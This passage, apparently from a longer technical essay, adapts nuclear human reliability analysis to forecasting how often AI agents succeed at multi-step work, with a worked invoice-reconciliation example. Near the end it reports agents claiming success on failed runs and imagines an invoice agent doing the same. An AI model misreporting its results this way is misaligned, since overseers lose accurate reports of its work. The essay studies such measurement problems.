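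We can estimate the probability for that branch from past jobs. Suppose 30 of 2,000 jobs failed, and eight of those failures had causes that appeared only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next job fails from a cause not yet seen is then about 8/2,000, or 0.4%. This assumes that the next job is like the previous ones. Causes that have already appeared but have no branch in the tree need to be added separately.

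### How well human reliability analysis has predicted

Parry (2010) noted that human reliability models are based on fairly sparse data from real events, which makes people sceptical of very low calculated probabilities. The best test of the models so far is NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), which involved organisations from ten countries and used a full-scale control-room simulator in Halden, Norway.

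Teams of analysts, most using different methods, predicted how crews would perform predefined actions. Real power-plant crews then performed the actions in the simulator, and a separate group of experts compared the predictions with the results. After a pilot phase, the study covered nine actions in accidents where a steam generator tube breaks and four in accidents where the steam generators lose their water supply.

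The final report assesses 14 analyses. Three used THERP in some form, two used SPAR-H, and others used ATHEANA and CREAM. The assessors compared the predicted error probabilities with the crews' failures. They also checked whether each team had correctly ranked the actions by difficulty and identified what would make them hard.

The predicted error probabilities were often far off. According to *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, the spread between the methods' results and the experiment was "close to three digits", presumably a factor approaching 1,000. Predictions were too low in one accident scenario and too high in another, so multiplying every error probability by the same safety factor would not have corrected them.

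The same paper says that the quality of an analysis depends largely on the analyst's knowledge and experience, because the methods give too little guidance. The NRC had already named inconsistency between practitioners as one of two frequent criticisms of the field in its 2006 evaluation of methods. (The other was that different methods make different assumptions and so get different results.)

Two analysts using SPAR-H can easily disagree. In the earlier example of a leaking cooling line, poor displays multiply the probability of a diagnosis error by 10, and a poor procedure multiplies it by 5. If one analyst considers both poor and another considers both adequate, their estimates are 50% and 1%, even though they start from the same nominal value.

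The NRC later supported a second study in an American plant's simulator, partly to address limitations of the first. Organisations from five countries took part, and the NRC reports significant agreement between the two studies' findings. *Assessment of HRA method predictions against operating crew performance* (2019) covers both studies, including comparisons between teams that used the same method.

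Simulator studies can't test the lowest error probabilities in an analysis. Suppose 12 crews attempt an action and none fails. The 95% upper bound on the error probability is 22%, so the result is compatible with both a prediction of 0.01% and a prediction of 10%. The Halden study estimated error probabilities from its observations with the Jeffreys prior, which would give a posterior mean of 3.8% for this hypothetical action. That figure would mostly reflect the prior and the small number of crews.

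These results are a strong reason not to use THERP's error probabilities for an AI agent, because those probabilities were unreliable even for the control rooms they were meant for. If one estimate of an agent's error probability per step is 0.1% and another is 3%, the chance of completing 100 independent steps without an error is 90% under the first estimate and 5% under the second. The disagreement at Halden was much larger than the one in this example.

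THERP's structure is more useful. Multiplying conditional probabilities along an event tree is valid wherever the numbers come from, but THERP's five levels of dependence are not guaranteed to be valid. The simulator studies tested whole analyses, so a bad prediction could have come from the error probabilities, the dependence levels or the analyst's understanding of the accident. Swain and Guttmann wanted analysts to use real data on dependence instead of their model wherever such data existed. They thought their error probabilities were good enough for comparing different designs and procedures within a plant, but only for rough comparisons between plants.

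### Testing success curves on longer tasks

An agent's success curve is easier to test, because the forecaster can fit it to short tasks, write down predictions for longer ones, and then run the agent on those longer tasks. The following curves are for a hypothetical agent that succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks.

| Task length | Exponential | Weibull, k = 0.7 | Log-logistic, β = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
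| 10 minutes | 93% | 90% | 91% |
| 30 minutes | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 64% | 70% | 69% |
| 4 hours | 17% | 38% | 41% |
| 16 hours | 0.08% | 8% | 17% |

On tasks of up to an hour, the Weibull and log-logistic curves differ by about one percentage point, so no realistic number of short tasks would be enough to tell them apart. But on 16-hour tasks, one curve predicts twice as many successes as the other.

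Suppose the agent then attempts 100 different 16-hour tasks and succeeds on 10. There are two common ways to score the predictions, and lower is better on both. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. The logarithmic score is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecast gave to what happened.

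| Curve | Predicted success | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.08% | 0.100 | 0.715 |
| Weibull | 8% | 0.090 | 0.328 |
| Log-logistic | 17% | 0.095 | 0.347 |

The Brier scores are close, even though the exponential gave each of the ten successes a probability below one in 1,000. The logarithmic score penalises this much more heavily, so it is the better choice when very small or very large probabilities matter.

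The 100 results rule out the exponential, but they favour the Weibull over the log-logistic by only about 7 to 1. Timing one person on each task would take 1,600 hours of skilled work, so a forecaster might have to accept that both curves are plausible.

The test can give misleading results unless the forecaster takes some precautions:

- The forecaster should choose the dividing line between short and long tasks before seeing any results, and put closely related tasks on the same side of it.
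- The short tasks must include enough failures to show how quickly success falls with length.
- Limits on tokens and tool calls should match those in real use. A limit that only affects long tasks can look like a rising hazard rate.
- Ten runs of one long task don't count as ten tasks.

In the comparison of curves described earlier, METR held out families of related tasks instead of long tasks. The remaining families probably included tasks of similar length, so this was a weaker test of extrapolation to longer tasks. Khanal and colleagues predicted success on longer tasks from results on shorter ones, but only with a geometric rule, which was too optimistic in some cases and too pessimistic in others.

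Forecasts built from an event tree need a similar check. A company with old logs can do one immediately by building the tree from jobs before a certain date and using it to predict the outcomes of later ones. Suppose the tree gave each of 50 later jobs about a 70% chance of success, and 28 of them (56%) succeeded. If the jobs are independent, the standard error is about 6.5 percentage points, so the forecasts were probably too optimistic.

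If the forecasts still rank the jobs well, the forecaster can correct them without rebuilding the tree. Lowering a 70% forecast to 56% multiplies the odds of success by 0.55. Applying the same factor to a 90% forecast lowers it to 83%. The correction needs testing on another set of jobs, because easy and hard jobs may need different corrections.

### What changes between test and use

A forecast can pass all these tests and still fail once the agent is in use, because something has changed. The likely causes produce different patterns in the data.

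| Change | What the data show | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| New tools or prompts | Errors change suddenly in the steps that use them, while other steps stay the same | Repeat saved steps with the old and new set-ups |
| New model version | Many kinds of step change at once, some for the better and some for the worse | Run both versions on the same steps |
| Different tasks | Error rates for each kind of step stay the same, but the mix changes or new kinds appear | Compare the mix with the test sample, and count steps that fit no category |
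| A grader that passes wrong results | Measured success stays high while users make more corrections | Have people inspect a random sample of passed work |

Comparing two model versions step by step on the same steps is a much more sensitive test for a difference between them than comparing their overall scores. Suppose the forecaster runs both on 200 saved steps, and the new version fails 14 that the old one got right and gets 4 right that the old one failed. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 3% of the time. The forecaster also has to measure recovery and dependence again, because the new version may detect its errors more or less often, or share different weaknesses with its reviewer.

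If the mix of tasks changes but the error rate for each kind of step doesn't, the forecaster can recalculate the forecast with the new mix. This doesn't work for steps unlike any in the sample.

A grader that accepts some wrong work can make the wrong curve appear to fit the results. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard rate and a one-hour half-life, and the grader accepts all correct work and 10% of wrong work.

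| Task length | True success | Measured success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 55% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 33% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 16% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 10% |

Measured success levels off near 10% instead of falling towards zero, so a curve with a falling hazard rate will fit better than the exponential, even though the agent's hazard rate is constant. Testing on held-out long tasks won't reveal that the rate is constant if the same grader marks them.

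The forecaster can correct the grader's pass rate by having people check a random sample of the jobs it passed. If the grader passes 80% of jobs, and people find that 6 of 60 sampled passes are wrong, true success is about 72%, assuming the grader never rejects correct work. The forecaster should check long and short tasks separately, because wrong results may be harder to spot in long ones.

Routine monitoring may take a while to reveal a change in the success rate. Suppose the forecast is 90% success, and the company reviews it whenever at least 10 jobs in a batch of 50 fail. If the forecast is still right, about 2.5% of batches will trigger a review. If true success has dropped to 80%, only 56% of batches will. Repeating a fixed set of saved steps after every known change will often find the problem sooner.

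The event tree may also need revision. The NRC warns against reusing an old risk model after a change without revisiting its assumptions, because analysts may have left out an error that now matters. For example, a forecaster who tested an agent without internet access had no reason to include a branch for sending data to the wrong website. If the agent later gets a browser, updating the existing error rates won't add the missing branch.

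### Reporting a range

The NRC wants analysts to report the mean of each important error probability and its uncertainty. The upper and lower bounds are typically a factor of 10 to 100 apart. Analysts can carry this uncertainty through to the final result with Monte Carlo simulation, drawing a value for each uncertain quantity, calculating the result, and repeating this thousands of times.

A common mistake is to simulate a separate error probability for each step when all the steps rely on the same estimate, which makes the forecast look more precise than it is. Suppose an agent's error probability is the same on every step and is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%. The chance of getting 100 steps right is then either 61% or 22%. If the simulation draws a separate value for each step, the high and low values nearly cancel out, and almost every simulated result falls between 33% and 40%.

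The NRC notes that a lognormal distribution can give probabilities above 1, so large error probabilities need another precaution. For example, a median error probability of 20% with an error factor of 10 gives an upper bound of 200%. Applying the factor of 10 to the odds instead gives a range of 2.4% to 71%.

Simulation doesn't include the uncertainty about which curve is right, so the forecaster has to add it separately. For the four-hour task in the earlier example, the exponential gives 17% and the other two curves give 38% and 41%. A forecaster who thinks the exponential has a 20% chance of being right and each of the others 40% would get a weighted average of 35%. Someone deciding whether to hand over a single job needs this average. Someone planning for hundreds of similar jobs also needs the range, because the success rate over all of them could be 17%.

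If a forecaster can identify a cause of much of the spread, such as how clear the instructions are, separate forecasts are more useful than one wide range. Each figure should come with the model version, tools, kinds of task and grading method it applies to, so that users know when to measure it again.

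## A complete forecast worked through with numbers

Suppose a company wants an agent to reconcile its invoices each month. The job has 60 steps, and it succeeds only if every step ends up right. All the inputs are assumptions:

| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Error on each of 50 routine steps, such as copying an invoice total | 0.5% |
| Error on each of 8 judgement steps, such as deciding whether a contract allows a price increase | 3% |
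| Error on each of 2 hard steps, such as tracing one payment across several disputed invoices | 10% |
| Chance that a check catches and repairs an error | 60% |
| Chance that the check damages a correct step | 0.1% |
| Chance that the brief is misleading, so that every attempt fails | 10% |

### From 49% to 88%

A run contains on average 0.25 errors on routine steps, 0.24 on judgement steps and 0.20 on hard steps. The two hard steps produce nearly as many errors as the 50 routine ones.

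With the check, the repair formula gives each routine step a 0.995 × 0.999 + 0.005 × 0.6 = 0.997005 chance of ending up right. If the checker is highly dependent on the worker, the checker's miss rate under THERP's equation rises from 40% to (1 + 0.4)/2 = 70%, so it repairs only 30% of errors.

| Case | Arithmetic | Success |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.995^50 × 0.97^8 × 0.9^2 | 49.4% |
| Independent check | 0.997005^50 × 0.98703^8 × 0.9591^2 | 71.3% |
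| Highly dependent check | 0.995505^50 × 0.97803^8 × 0.9291^2 | 57.7% |
| Independent check, brief misleading 10% of the time | 0.9 × 0.713 | 64.2% |
| Three attempts, independent check, brief always sound | 1 − 0.287^3 | 97.6% |
| Three attempts, independent check, brief misleading 10% of the time | 0.9 × 0.976 | 87.9% |

The last two rows assume that each attempt starts from a clean copy of the accounts and that a final test accepts all correct results and rejects all wrong ones.

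The 97.6% leaves out the chance of a misleading brief. A forecaster who knew only the 64.2% success rate for one attempt and treated all failures as independent would predict 1 − 0.358^3, or 95.4%. Both figures are too high, because a new attempt can't fix a misleading brief. A fourth attempt would add only 1.5 percentage points, and no number of attempts can raise success above 90%.

### How realistic the inputs are

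The error rate for routine steps looks cautious if the invoices are tidy. Huang, Malwe and Wang (2026), in *When Agents Fail to Act*, gave a team of three agents 1,980 synthetic invoice-reconciliation cases. The agents completed at least 97.8% of cases with six of the seven closed models tested, all from 2024 and 2025, usually in 8 to 10 steps. If errors are independent, completing 97.8% of cases with 8.5 required steps implies an error rate of about 0.26% per step. With the seventh model, GPT-4.1-nano, they completed 85.7%, which implies an error rate of about 1.8% per step for the same number of required steps.

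The error rate could be much higher if the agent writes out a long ledger in one go. In *Staying on Task*, Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg (2026) had open-weight models transform long lists of records with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. At the longest length, DeepSeek V4 Flash got 96.1% of arithmetic records right, an error rate of 3.9%, or nearly eight times the assumed 0.5%. Removing the record numbers made models lose their place and cut average accuracy by about two thirds on sorting and lookup tasks. The company should therefore number its invoices and have the agent process them in small batches.

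(The same experiment shows how unevenly errors fall. Across all tasks at that length, DeepSeek got 55% of records right on average, yet 17% of its documents had no errors at all. With hundreds of independent records per document, practically none would have been perfect.)

For judgement steps, 3% may be optimistic. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected runs from five models, ranging from a small Qwen3 model to GPT-5. Runs on τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, averaged 14 steps, and about half succeeded. A constant fatal-error risk of about 5% per step would produce that success rate. Newer models should do better.

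Fan and colleagues also had people label every step. On τ²-bench, the labellers marked 8% of steps as wrong in successful runs and 48% in failed ones. Neither figure is suitable as the forecast's step error probability, because errors in successful runs were evidently repaired or harmless, and labellers had to count every later step that relied on an uncorrected error as another error.

The 10% for hard steps is plausible only with a good set-up. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) asked models to build agents for business tasks, one of which was checking supplier invoices against contracts and company policy. Claude Opus 5 built three agents in each set-up, and the score counted only the worst of the three on each test case. The score was 97% in one set-up, 82% in another, and 26% in a third where the model also tried to improve its agents against tests it had written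 itself. According to Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*, the best of 19 models was 77.3% accurate on 101 accounting workflows, each of which may contain several steps. DualEntry, which ran that test, sells accounting software.

A check that repairs 60% of errors would be good. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted single faults in correct runs of a simulated refund desk. A model told to inspect every step caught 86% of the faults and raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs. If the agent then repaired 75% of the errors it was told about, as in Dastidar's spreadsheet tests, it would fix 64% of all errors.

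Other results are less encouraging. In *AndroidFlux* (2026), an error detector for agents that operate phones found 38% to 70% of first errors, depending on the model that made them. It was tuned to avoid false labels, so it missed more errors. If 75% of the detected errors were repaired, the combined rate of detection and repair would be 28% to 53%. Dastidar's own check repaired only 15% of errors.

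A checker's accuracy depends heavily on what it can see. When Mohammadi showed the same model only the customer's request and the final reply, it caught 61% of faults but also flagged 33% of clean runs. When a fault left the reply unchanged, the model flagged the faulty run exactly as often as the clean one, so it did no better than chance on those faults. So an invoice checker needs to see the purchase orders and the agent's actions as well as the finished ledger.

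Some evidence also supports treating a related checker as highly dependent. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared 37 models in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* and found that checking helped most when the checker came from a different model family. Stronger models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in their own family. When Dastidar replaced a small trained checker with the same model that had edited the spreadsheet, the number of rescued tasks fell from six to two. The miss rate rose from 85% to 95%, which corresponds to a degree of dependence of 0.67 in THERP's equation, above the "high" level. But this estimate rests on a difference of four tasks, and the two checkers also differed in their training.

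The chance of damaging a correct step is the hardest input to find evidence for, because few studies measure what an agent does after a false alarm. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) cites a language-model checker that rejected 16% of correct maths answers. If the agent damaged its work after one in 16 such rejections, the damage rate would be 1%, ten times the assumed value.

That checker also accepted 34% of wrong answers, so the assumption of a perfect final test looks doubtful. Choosing among the three attempts with this checker instead of a perfect test would lower success from 88% to 79%, even if the checker never rejected correct work. A panel of models might not help much, since Gupta and Joshi also cite a finding that nine judges provided about as much information as two independent votes.

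Two studies suggest different values for the chance of a misleading brief, which the invoice forecast sets at 10%. Wang and colleagues traced 4 of their 95 failed runs to a defective brief, and 13 to any fault at the stage where the agents received the task, including managers who garbled it. In the forecast, a misleading brief causes 0.10/0.358, or 28%, of failed single attempts. Matching Wang and colleagues' shares would require lowering the chance of a misleading brief to between 1% and 4%. But benchmark questions are usually written with more care than office requests. When Srivastava and colleagues simulated business users who gave details only when asked, the best model obtained just 65% of the requirements. Some missing requirements would do no harm, so 35% is too high, but 10% seems reasonable.

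### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time from its assumed value. The ranges are rough judgements based on the evidence above. The rows are ordered by how much each input affects the chance of success on a single attempt, which the forecast puts at 64%. The last column shows the chance of success within three attempts, which the forecast puts at 88%.

| Input | Range | Success, one attempt | Success, three attempts |
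|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to correct steps | 0% to 1% | 68% to 37% | 89% to 72% |
| Errors caught and repaired | 80% to 15% | 74% to 47% | 89% to 80% |
| Routine error | 0.1% to 2% | 70% to 48% | 89% to 81% |
| Misleading brief | 1% to 25% | 71% to 53% | 97% to 73% |
| Judgement error | 1% to 8% | 68% to 55% | 89% to 84% |
| Hard-step error | 3% to 25% | 68% to 56% | 89% to 85% |
| Wrong results that pass the final test | 0% to 34% | no effect | 88% to 79% |

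The first concern is that the check could damage correct steps, because this can happen on all 60 steps. If the chance is 1% per step, the check adds about 0.6 errors per run, almost as many as the agent makes by itself. If it is above roughly 0.7%, the company would do better without the check.

With three attempts, the misleading brief has the largest effect because retries fix most other failures. Someone planning to allow retries should therefore work on the brief before trying to make the agent more accurate on hard steps.

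The ranking depends on how wide the ranges are. If the forecaster instead halves each source of failure one at a time, cutting the checker's miss rate from 40% to 20% raises success on a single attempt from 64% to 74%. Halving any other input adds less than four percentage points.

### After 20 real runs

Suppose the company now tries the agent once on each of 20 different batches of invoices, and 9 attempts succeed. That is a 45% success rate, compared with a forecast of 64%.

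People or reliable records, rather than the agent, have to decide which runs succeeded. According to *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), agents claimed success in 13% to 79% of their failed runs on τ²-bench, depending on the model. The share was 45% for airline tasks and 48% for retail tasks, both of which let only the agent change the records. If the invoice agent claimed success in 5 of its 11 failures, a company relying on its claims would count 14 successes out of 20, or 70%, and think the forecast was about right.

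If the true success rate were 64%, 20 runs would produce nine or fewer successes about 6% of the time. The result is a reason to lower the forecast, but 20 runs are too few to replace it, because the 95% interval for the success rate is 23% to 68%.

The forecaster can combine the original forecast with the 9 successes in 20 real runs by deciding how many real runs the forecast should count as. Ten seems generous enough, since changing a single input can move the forecast so far. Ten runs at 64.2% contribute 6.4 successes, so the revised estimate is (6.4 + 9)/(10 + 20), or 51%, with a 95% range of roughly 34% to 69%. If the forecast counted as 50 runs, the estimate would be 59%.

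The assumption that the checker is independent and repairs 60% of errors is the first one to question. That repair rate is near the favourable end of the published results, and making the checker highly dependent would alone lower the forecast to 0.9 × 0.577, or 52%. A high damage rate would lower it further, but two of the checkers raised no false alarms on correct work.

The success count alone can't confirm this suspicion, because a worse brief or more routine errors would explain nine successes about equally well. The forecaster should go through all 20 logs, including the successful ones, and count how many errors the check repaired. At the assumed rates, the agent would make about 14 errors in 20 runs. A count of only 4 repairs in 14 errors would be about 17 times as likely with a 30% repair rate as with a 60% rate.

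Retrying the failed batches tests the brief. Under the original assumptions, a batch that fails three times in a row has an 82% chance of having a misleading brief. (A batch of unusually difficult invoices could look the same, so someone still has to read the brief.)

The cause of the fall to 51% determines how much retries will help. If the cause is weak checking, three attempts with a reliable final test should succeed about 83% of the time. If it is misleading briefs, the figure is only 70%, and the company would gain more from rewriting its instructions than from running the agent again.
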